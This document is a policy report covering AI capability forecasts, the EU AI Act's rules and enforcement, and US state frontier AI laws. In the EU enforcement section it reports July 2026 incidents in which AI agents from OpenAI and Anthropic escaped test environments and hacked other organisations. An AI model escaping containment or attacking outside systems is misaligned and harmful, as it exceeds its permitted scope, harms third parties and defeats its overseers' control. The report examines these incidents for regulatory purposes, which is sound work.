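Many recent forecasts start from a measurement instead of a survey. METR, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, California, times people on a set of programming tasks and gives the same tasks to AI models. It then fits a curve to each model's success rate and finds the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists these results:

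| Model | Released | Length of task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

Semafor's *Large language models improving exponentially, report finds* (2025) describes METR's original estimate, published in March 2025, that the length of tasks AI could do was doubling every seven months. By April 2026 some forecasters had cut their estimate of the doubling time to about four months. At that rate, task lengths would grow 64-fold (2^6) in the two years a legislature might take to pass a law. An AI that could do tasks that take a person 12 hours when the bill was introduced could do tasks that take 768 hours, or about 19 weeks of full-time work, when it passed. With a doubling time of seven months, task lengths would grow only 11-fold,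 to about three weeks of full-time work.

The latest measurements are too noisy to show which doubling time is right. METR's 95% range for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. The range is wide because Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest problems in the set, which left METR few failures to estimate its limit from. If we treat GPT-5's 3 hours as exact, that range fits a doubling time of anywhere from about six weeks to eight months.

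Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the measure provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace human workers. The tasks must be ones a computer can score, the AI works alone, and mistakes seldom have lasting consequences. METR also timed a small and, in Witkin's view, biased sample of people. These are good reasons not to treat a 12-hour result as a day and a half of an employee's work.

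These objections are weaker reasons to doubt the speed of improvement. Before METR added Anthropic's Mythos model to its results, the longest tasks that AI could do with 80% success took about 1.5 hours, an eighth of the length at 50%. Witkin acknowledges that both figures have grown at similar rates. An eightfold gap is three doublings, so if the doubling time is four months, AI reaches any given task length at 80% success about a year after reaching it at 50%. A measure that included teamwork and costly mistakes might grow more slowly, but nobody has run one for long enough to know.

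### How forecasters have done since 2025

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, compared 18 months of forecasts with what had happened. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, includes these results:

| Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
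| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of tasks done with 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

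The general public and superforecasters, the people with the best record of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, as things they expected within six months took six to 18 months.

Todd argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030, so he is not a neutral judge, but he counts his own misses and most of the outcomes are easy to check. The misses are closer to one large surprise than to five independent ones. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, and forecasters who expected a return to the older, slower trend were wrong about mathematics, programming and revenue at once.

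The forecasts were better on the wider economy. Todd and most others expected AI to have little effect on employment or national output by now, and it has had little. None of the scored questions were about when advanced AI will arrive, since nobody can score those forecasts until it does.

Superforecasters have since changed their view. In a spring 2026 survey in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, they expected AI to do eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, two years earlier than experts did and nine years earlier than the public did.

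### "AI 2027" and its revisions

The best-known forecast of short timelines is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. In it, AI systems take over the work of AI research and reach superintelligence by the end of 2027. Its authors thought this was the most likely course of events, but their median dates were later, because such AI could arrive decades later than in the scenario but only a few years sooner.

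The group now forecasts three milestones:

- An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code.
- A Superhuman AI Researcher is an AI so good at research that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.
- Top-Expert-Dominating AI is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks. This comes closest to advanced AI.

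In December 2025 the group released a new model with later dates. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, then brought them forward in April, partly because task lengths were doubling faster than they had thought. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, moved them forward again in August, and a further update followed in November:

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
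|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid 2028 | Mid 2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

In August, Lifland gave an 80% chance that the Automated Coder would arrive between June 2027 and October 2070, a 43-year range that a finance ministry would find hard to plan around.

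A simple version of the August model shows why small disagreements produce such different dates. It starts from uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, and assumes that the gain (uplift minus 1) keeps doubling at a steady rate:

1. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, so the gain was 1. He thought it would have to reach 19, an uplift of 20, for an Automated Coder.
2. Growing 19-fold takes log₂ 19 = 4.25 doublings.
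3. At five months each, that is 21 months, which gives May 2028.

If the gain doubled every 3.5 months, as surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested, the date would be November 2027. If current uplift were only 1.2, the top of the range METR found in an experiment, the date would be May 2029, even with a five-month doubling time. Programmers may well overestimate how much AI helps them, but METR believed its result was too low because people who expected AI to be useful were less willing to take part.

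### METR's estimate of acceleration at Anthropic

The evidence behind the November update came from inside Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied Anthropic's internal test results, training records, computing use and staff surveys. It also interviewed about 15 employees, and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November.

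METR's main calculation uses an index that combines models' scores on many tests. Since October 2025, the index for Anthropic's models has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR weighed this with the other evidence and judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

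METR attributed most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, and was confident that faster growth in computing power for training had not caused the change. Anthropic's employees still directed the work and mainly used the models as assistants. In informal polls, they reported being about 12 times as productive with the newest model, but METR treated those answers as very weak evidence. People gave them with little thought, and feeling 12 times as productive doesn't mean that the company is working 12 times as fast.

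Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarises several weaknesses of the estimate. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and may exaggerate progress on others. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in that conclusion and had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times. The true acceleration could also grow as AI takes over more of the research.

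Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential material, and it removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the removed details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the research but found it hard to say by how much. METR accepts no payment for such work, but AI companies give it free use of their models.

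The public evidence alone is less striking. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released models could see one sudden jump and otherwise steady progress. The case for continuing acceleration depends on models that only Anthropic and METR had seen.

Five days later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converted METR's figures into a 1.7-fold acceleration of research caused by AI. (If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling, its share is 2^0.8, or about 1.7.) This acceleration was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Speeding up the whole research effort 1.7-fold is more impressive than raising employees' productivity by the same factor, because even very productive researchers must wait for experiments.

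All the authors now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, and they give Top-Expert-Dominating AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. They assume nobody deliberately slows development. Simple extrapolations of different trends gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Their full model gave February 2027 when they kept only the simulations that matched the 1.7-fold acceleration.

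Several of these methods use data from the same company, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. The low end of METR's range would put AI's contribution at a 1.2-fold acceleration and the high end at 2.4-fold, instead of 1.7-fold. In August, even the group's most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance of an acceleration as large as 1.7-fold by November. The forecasters could not say with confidence where their model had gone wrong. Because it failed so badly within three months, its forecasts for the following year are less trustworthy and could be too high or too low.

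### Whether institutions can speed up

William MacAskill and Finn Moorhouse argued in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI able to do research could compress a century of technological progress into a decade or less. Governments would face new weapons, new ways to seize power and new disputes over resources in quick succession. People would still need as long to think and negotiate, so institutions would not speed up with the technology. Limits under the ozone treaty came 15 years after scientists warned of the damage. If technology moved ten times as fast, 150 years of change at the old pace would happen during a response of that length.

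MacAskill and Moorhouse want governments to begin preparing before the acceleration starts, because some decisions must be made before AI is good enough to help with them. When the Council on Foreign Relations surveyed 350 foreign policy experts in July 2026, almost all agreed that governments were failing to keep pace with AI.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, gave the main reply in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish inventing a technology from putting it to use. Factories took decades to reorganise around electric motors, and hospitals or banks must change their routines, train staff and satisfy regulators before they can rely on AI. If adoption is slow, society can correct mistakes along the way. AI's modest effects on employment so far support their argument. The 56-year gap between the surveys' two dates might also support it, if respondents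 expected slow adoption.

Slow diffusion gives less protection against dangers that arise inside an AI company. Anthropic can use a new model in its own research on the day training ends, without waiting for other industries to adopt it. Slow diffusion also gives less protection against someone who wants to build a weapon, because they need only one working system. Narayanan and Kapoor conceded part of this in November 2025, in a joint article with the *AI 2027* team. They agreed that AI able to do everything people can do would not be a normal technology if companies built and deployed it soon, and that governments should watch for a secret, self-accelerating research programme. They still doubted that such AI was near. The remaining disagreement is about whether progress inside the companies can get far ahead of progress elsewhere. METR's findings are evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's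 position on this, though not decisive evidence.

AI could also speed up government. Suppose half the work on a two-year law is research and drafting, which AI does ten times faster, and the other half is hearings, bargaining and votes, which people have to do themselves. The law then takes about 13 months, and task lengths grow tenfold before it passes instead of 64-fold.

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) used language models to write most of *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the policy research organisation RAND, between October and December 2025. This let a small team cover a large literature quickly, but the researchers still had to correct invented citations and put the report through peer review. While they were writing, four companies released major new models within 25 days, and during the review two of those companies released newer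 ones within minutes of each other.

### Choosing policies without a date

Sarma and colleagues advise governments to prepare for a range of dates instead of arguing over the most likely one. Military planners do this for a war that they consider improbable. Policies differ in how much they depend on the date:

| Policy | Advanced AI in 2 years | Advanced AI in 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Independent testing of models, incident reports, expert staff in government | Useful if it starts now | Useful |
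| A legal power to halt dangerous training, held in reserve | Useful | Useful, with little cost until someone uses it |
| An immediate pause in training | May buy time for safety work | Mostly delays benefits |
| University programmes and slow administrative reforms | Too late | Useful |

The policies in the first two rows are the easiest to justify, because they help whichever forecast is right. The Welsh reforms described in the previous section, with their 20-year programme, belong in the last row. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments wait to see how AI affects jobs before adjusting employment policy, but base safety measures on what AI can do.

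An immediate pause is harder to judge, because the warning that prompts it may be a false alarm. Suppose a pause does 10 units of harm, there is a 30% chance that dangerous AI is two years away, and, if it is, a pause has a 50% chance of preventing 100 units of harm. The expected benefit is 0.3 × 0.5 × 100 = 15 units, which is 5 more than the harm. Now suppose that a false alarm would also lead people to ignore the next warning, doing another 10 units of harm. The 70% chance of a false alarm then raises the expected harm by 7 units to 17, which is more than the expected benefit.

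A trigger agreed in advance can reduce this cost. Suppose the government pauses training only if AI passes a specified test. AI will pass whenever the danger is near and, as a false alarm, in a further 10% of all cases. The expected cost falls to 0.4 × 10 + 0.1 × 10 = 5. Even if waiting for the test halves the pause's chance of success, the expected benefit is 7.5, still more than the cost.

A larger loss can reverse the result. If the loss is 1,000 instead of 100, pausing at once is worth 150 − 17 = 133, while waiting for the trigger is worth 75 − 5 = 70. People who accept the same forecast can therefore disagree about a pause. Those who think AI could cause extinction can reasonably accept many false alarms, while those who expect serious but recoverable harm can reasonably wait for more evidence.

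A trigger works only if there is still time to act once it is reached. One trigger that Sarma and colleagues propose is AI completing, on its own, software projects that involve several weeks of work. If the length of project AI can complete doubles every four months from 12 hours in February 2026, it would reach 80 hours, or two weeks of full-time work, in January 2027. Companies could reach the trigger before most legislatures had agreed on a response, so governments would need to decide on the response when they choose the trigger.

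## The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in April 2021 and gained the power to enforce its rules for the most capable models in August 2026. In those five years, AI changed so much that legislators had to add a category of technology to the bill during negotiations.

### From uses to models

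The Commission based its proposal on what people use AI for. Software that screens job applicants can do serious harm, so its makers would have strict duties, while the makers of a spam filter would have none. Uuk explains in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* (2026) that this approach did not suit general-purpose models because thousands of different applications can run on one model. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* compares a high-risk application to a supersonic aircraft and a general-purpose model to a jet engine that manufacturers can fit to many machines.

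Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that helped shape the rules for these models. The institute and others told the Commission about the gap in August 2021, fifteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. National governments discussed it during 2022 and agreed late that year that developers of general-purpose systems should have some duties. After ChatGPT made the question urgent, the European Parliament proposed separate rules in June 2023, and negotiators settled the text that December.

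Under the final Act, providers of general-purpose models must document them, give information to companies that build on them, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of free, open-source models have only the last two duties. Providers of the most capable models, open or closed, must also test them for dangerous behaviour, protect them from theft and attack, and report serious incidents.

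The table lists the main legal steps alongside the previous section's METR measurements of the length of programming task that AI could complete with a 50% success rate.

| Date | Legal step | Length of task |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act | Under 30 seconds |
| December 2023 | Negotiators agree on the text | 4 minutes |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force | Between 4 and 40 minutes |
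| August 2025 | Duties for model providers begin | 3 hours |
| August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties | About 12 hours in February, the latest figure |

Task lengths grew about 180-fold between the agreement and the start of enforcement. Some of the delay in enforcement was deliberate, since companies needed time to comply and the Commission had to hire staff. Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

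### The training-compute threshold

The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning risk on the scale of a whole society. The Commission's examples include chemical and biological incidents, large cyberattacks and loss of control over AI (McNeil, 2026, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*). Article 51 presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic (text published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya).

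A common rule of thumb for the computation used in training is

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^24 operations and falls just below the threshold. With 17 trillion tokens, it would be just above.

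WilmerHale's *Navigating Generative AI Under the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that a developer whose model passes the computation threshold must tell the Commission within two weeks, but may argue that the model poses no systemic risk. The advantage of the rule is that developers can estimate how much computation they will use before training begins, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do.

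The threshold becomes less accurate as technology improves. The Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* cites estimates that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year, while the computation used in training grows four- to fivefold. If both trends held from December 2023 to August 2026, developers could match the abilities of an older model at the threshold with about a nineteenth of the computation, and the new model would fall outside the presumption. The largest training runs would also have grown 40- to 70-fold, so the threshold would cover many models far behind the best.

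The threshold also does not count computation at the time of use, the gap that the *International AI Safety Report* points out. The developer of the 9 × 10^24 model could run it with a hundred times the usual computation on a hard question and still stay below the threshold. This might be too expensive for customers' everyday use, but a company with plenty of chips could do it for its own research, where a few very good answers may be worth the money.

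Legislators anticipated part of this. The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, which is a shorter procedure than passing a law. It can also classify a model as a systemic risk even if it falls below the threshold, based on its abilities, number of users or other criteria. A panel of 60 independent scientists can alert the Commission to such models. But someone has to notice the model first, and that is hardest when a company uses it only internally.

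### The code of practice

The Act leaves most details of testing and security to a code of practice, which experts can revise without amending the law. Nearly a thousand people and organisations took part in drafting the first version. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, published that version in July 2025, less than a year after the Act entered into force.

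More than twenty companies have signed the code of practice, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and find their own way to prove that they do. The EU says the codes have "limited legal effect" and that signing one creates no presumption that a company meets the law.

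The code is voluntary, so companies can decline to sign if it becomes too demanding. Its drafters must keep it acceptable to the main developers, although the binding duties behind it give the drafters more leverage than a purely voluntary agreement would. Mondaq points out that Anthropic took the kind of precaution the code recommends when it limited its Mythos model to vetted partners in 2026. Anthropic might have done so without the code, since it said it wanted to reduce the risk of misuse and give defenders time to prepare.

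### Amending the Act in seven months

The duties for high-risk uses were due to begin in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them in a package called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Parliament approved the package on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The Council, which represents national governments, adopted it on 29 June, and it took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

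Providers of stand-alone systems, such as software for screening job applicants, now have until December 2027 to comply. The deadline for AI built into products such as lifts and toys moved from August 2027 to August 2028. The timetable for the rules on general-purpose models did not change, so the Omnibus delayed protection against discrimination and faulty products more than protection against existential risk.

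The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives the official reasons for the change. Standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that tell companies how to comply, and member states were late setting up their supervisory authorities. Starting on time would have raised costs without making the rules work properly. In the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*, ministers also presented the change as a way to make Europe more competitive.

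In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) considers the Act too demanding and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". In her view, Brussels only gave itself more time. People who want strict rules have more reason to worry about a grace period in the law. If a company lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the new date, it can keep selling the same design afterwards without meeting the new duties. Postponing the date by sixteen months therefore gives companies sixteen more months to qualify new designs for this exemption.

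The EU took 38 months to make the Act and just over seven months to amend it. The amendment was faster partly because changing a date is simpler than defining AI or deciding which uses are dangerous. The deadline also gave negotiators a reason to agree. Opponents of a new law can usually win by delaying it, because the existing rules stay in force. Here, if negotiators had failed to agree, companies would have had to obey rules for which they had no standards and, in some countries, no regulator.

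The benefits of postponement were also concentrated. Pala (2026) reports that companies and national governments both wanted more time, and they were well placed to ask for it. The people who might lose protection, such as job applicants whom a faulty program would reject, were scattered and mostly unaware of it, a pattern the argument from neglect describes on a larger scale.

But the same package also added a ban, effective December 2026, on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. Legislators introduced it after a scandal involving xAI's chatbot Grok. The victims were easy to identify and few companies wanted to defend the practice. The EU can evidently tighten a law quickly under those conditions, but a limit on training more capable models would meet far more resistance.

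### What experts expected

In mid-2024, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues asked 29 European policymakers, academics and other experts whether regulation could keep up with technological change (*Governing rapid technological change*, 2025). They used the Delphi method, in which researchers question a panel in several rounds. Their version was meant to bring out disagreements rather than produce a consensus.

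Eighteen of the 22 people in the first round thought AI would probably outpace governments over the next ten years, leaving gaps in regulation. Respondents were less pessimistic about the AI Act. About a third expected its approach to hold up as general-purpose models improved, a quarter thought this unlikely and the rest were neutral. The gap between what respondents wanted and what they expected was widest for international rules. Some 86% wanted strong global governance of AI by the end of the decade, and 28% thought it likely.

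These percentages come from a small group. The researchers invited 203 people but received only two responses from industry in the first round and one in the second. The experts were also predicting how the Act would work before anyone had applied it. One objected that regulation does not always lag, because its purpose is to set out values that new technologies must respect.

The expert panel ranked enough money and staff for enforcement as the most important factor in keeping the Act up to date, above the wording of the Act's definitions. Four fifths of the experts opposed continued reliance on industry standards and codes of practice.

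The AI Office had more than 125 employees in July 2026, and the Commission then announced 38 more. Its unit for evaluating models had 36 people when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A team that size may be able to question a handful of leading developers, but could hardly repeat their tests.

### Powers and their limits

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models for testing and require companies to reduce risks. It can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). Three per cent of turnover is about eleven days' sales, and a company might decide that a lead of several months over its rivals is worth more.

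Lawyers disagree about whether the Commission can take a model off the market. Uuk lists this among the Commission's powers, but Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer quoted by MLex (2026), says fines are the strongest measure available. Article 93 lets the Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, so its power depends largely on what happens when a provider refuses. Scannell adds that a model might remain available online anyway.

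Because the Commission's enforcement powers began a year after the duties, officials could not demand access to Mythos in April 2026, when Anthropic announced that it could outperform people at finding and exploiting security flaws. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that the Commission did not have access and that a spokesman could only promise to obtain it, if needed, once the powers began in August. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reports that the agency was testing the newer Mythos 5 by September.

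Enforcement also depends on political will. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that researchers and campaigners urged the Commission to use its powers early, and that one of them said the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. President Trump had just threatened that the EU would pay "a very big price" for fining Google under another law, and most of the leading AI developers are American.

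### The inquiries and the testing exemption

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. It asked leading developers about security, outside testing and model monitoring, and sent separate requests to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

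In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents disclosed that July, in which their AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other organisations. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* reported that both companies had replied by 24 November. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesman confirmed only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies.

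If proceedings open then, they will begin five or six months after the disclosures. If the length of tasks AI can do doubles every four months, it would more than double in that period, before the Commission had decided whether anyone broke the law.

The Commission may also find that the Act does not apply. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. It is unclear whether the exemption covers a test that was supposed to stay inside a closed environment but did not.

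A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the rules would not apply during testing, but would once a model escaped and affected the EU market. The Commission has told MLex that internal use might count as placing a model on the market, and that it would judge each case separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this does not give companies legal certainty. He wants the Commission to explain its interpretation, and thinks the Act would need updating if the exemption proved broad.

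There are good arguments for reading the research exemption narrowly. Article 55 requires providers of systemic-risk models to assess and reduce risks from developing them, which would make little sense if the law ignored everything before release. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) sets out four readings under which the Act covers models that a company uses only internally, but treats the research exemption as a complex objection. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) also argues that unreleased models may fall under the Act, and notes that the model with the broadest confirmed role in OpenAI's incident was one the company used only internally.

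The official's reading would work reasonably well for a hacked website, since the Commission could fine the company and require better safeguards for the next test. But it would be useless for an existential risk, because the duties would begin only after the model had escaped. The question is more pressing if, as forecast in the previous section, AI speeds up research inside the companies before outsiders can use the same models.

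### Too slow or early enough?

The Commission's 2021 proposal did not adequately address general-purpose models, so Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, was too generous when she said in Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* that "Europe anticipated this development". Uuk's more modest claim, that legislators adapted the bill as the technology changed, is more accurate. The Centre for Future Generations predicted that the Act would be hard to amend, but the Omnibus is evidence against this, at least for amendments that companies want.

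The EU's response for general-purpose models took five years from the warning in August 2021. Passing the law took almost three years, the duties began about a year later, and the Commission could enforce them a year after that. Governments took three times as long to bring limits on ozone-depleting chemicals into force.

Starting early helped even though the first draft was partly wrong. If the Commission had waited until ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to propose the Act, and had then taken as long to get from proposal to enforcement, its enforcement powers would have begun in early 2028. Because a bill was already before Parliament, negotiators could add the new rules in about a year. But because they started before anyone fully understood the technology, legislators set a threshold that soon became a poorer guide to what a model could do.

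If AI that can replace human researchers arrives during 2027, as some forecasters expect, the Commission will have had its powers for five to seventeen months. It will probably be able to question the developers and test some of their models. It has no express power to stop a training run, and most of the companies that would do the training are in the United States.

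## American AI law, state and federal

California, New York and Illinois enacted laws on frontier AI between September 2025 and July 2026. Congress has enacted none, although most of the leading developers are American. The states won support for their laws largely by dropping the strictest rules. All three laws make companies describe the dangers of their models and report serious incidents, but none lets officials stop the release of a dangerous model.

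### SB 1047 and the veto

Scott Wiener, a California state senator, introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. It covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and more than $100 million worth of computing power. According to the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, a developer would have had to:

- write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down promptly, both before training began
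- keep the model out of use if there was an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon
- hire an outside auditor every year from 2026.

CIO Dive reported that a first violation that endangered the public could have brought a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and a second up to 30%. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing power, the fines could have reached $100 million and $300 million.

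The state Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 in May. According to Bustamante, Wiener amended it in August on the industry's advice, dropping a proposed state regulator for frontier models. Technology companies still campaigned hard against the bill (Brice, 2024, *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*), and OpenAI opposed it. Both chambers passed the amended version, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

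In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he objected that the bill selected models by size, which could give the public a false sense of security while smaller models became just as dangerous. He also objected that it would apply strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model. That objection is weak for catastrophic risks, because a model that can help someone build a weapon is dangerous even if most customers use it to write emails. His objection to selecting models by size is stronger, but a year later he signed a law with the same threshold of 10^26 operations.

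### What the three enacted laws require

In January 2025 Wiener introduced a narrower bill, SB 53, which the law firm Goodwin (2025) calls the nation's first frontier AI safety law. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 reuse most of SB 53's definitions.

| | SB 1047, California | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York | SB 315, Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
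| Introduced | 7 February 2024 | 7 January 2025 | 27 March 2025 | 24 January 2025 |
| Signed | Vetoed 29 September 2024 | 29 September 2025 | 19 December 2025, final text 27 March 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
| In effect | Never | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, audits a year later |
| Introduction to effect | None | 12 months | 21 months | 23 months, or 35 for audits |
| Ability to shut down models | Yes | No | No | No |
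| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Largest fine for a first violation | 10% of training computation cost | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |

The enacted laws apply to any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations. These developers must publish basic information about each new model and report "critical safety incidents". Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and regularly send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from using their own models internally. GovBuddy's *SB 53* defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The risk counts only if the model contributes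 by helping to make a weapon, by committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping control.

California gave up the shutdown requirement, the ban on unreasonably risky models and the audits. New York made its concessions after the legislature had passed the bill. Governor Kathy Hochul complained that the bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and signed it on condition that legislators amend it. The amendments cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The final law also omits outside audits and whistleblower protections,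 according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. In return, New York gets a specialist office in its Department of Financial Services, which can write further rules and charge developers for its costs.

Illinois restored the audits but postponed them and the published frameworks until January 2028. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, and only five legislators voted against it (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). The 23 months in the table overstate how long Illinois took to write its AI law, because SB 315 began as a technical change to a law on predatory loans and senators later replaced the whole text (Digital Policy Alert, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) including testing requirement*).

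Legislators had a warning by February 2024, when SB 1047 described the danger. California's disclosure rules took effect 23 months later, and New York's will take effect after 35 months. Yearly audits will begin in Illinois after 47 months, two years later than SB 1047 would have started them in California. All three states are still faster than the EU, which took five years to go from a warning about general-purpose models to enforceable rules.

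### Would these laws prevent a catastrophe?

The state laws could speed up the first part of the response, which is recognising the danger. The confidential summaries are especially useful because they cover models that nobody outside the company can use. If AI begins to speed up research inside a company, as METR found at Anthropic, state officials may learn of the resulting risks before customers do. New York may pass the summaries on to other governments.

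The officials who receive a warning can do little about it themselves. A state's attorney general can sue a company that hides information or breaks its own framework, but a $1 million fine equals about ten minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year. The fine may matter less to the company than the embarrassment of a public lawsuit, and neither would matter after human extinction.

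Each company decides how strict its framework is. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, an advocacy group that helped shape the Illinois law, told Dougherty that a company could do everything it had promised and still release something risky. The auditor would confirm that the company had kept its promises. TechNet, an industry group, made nearly the opposite complaint, that auditors would have to make highly subjective judgements because no national standards exist. Both objections would be much weaker if a government set minimum safety standards.

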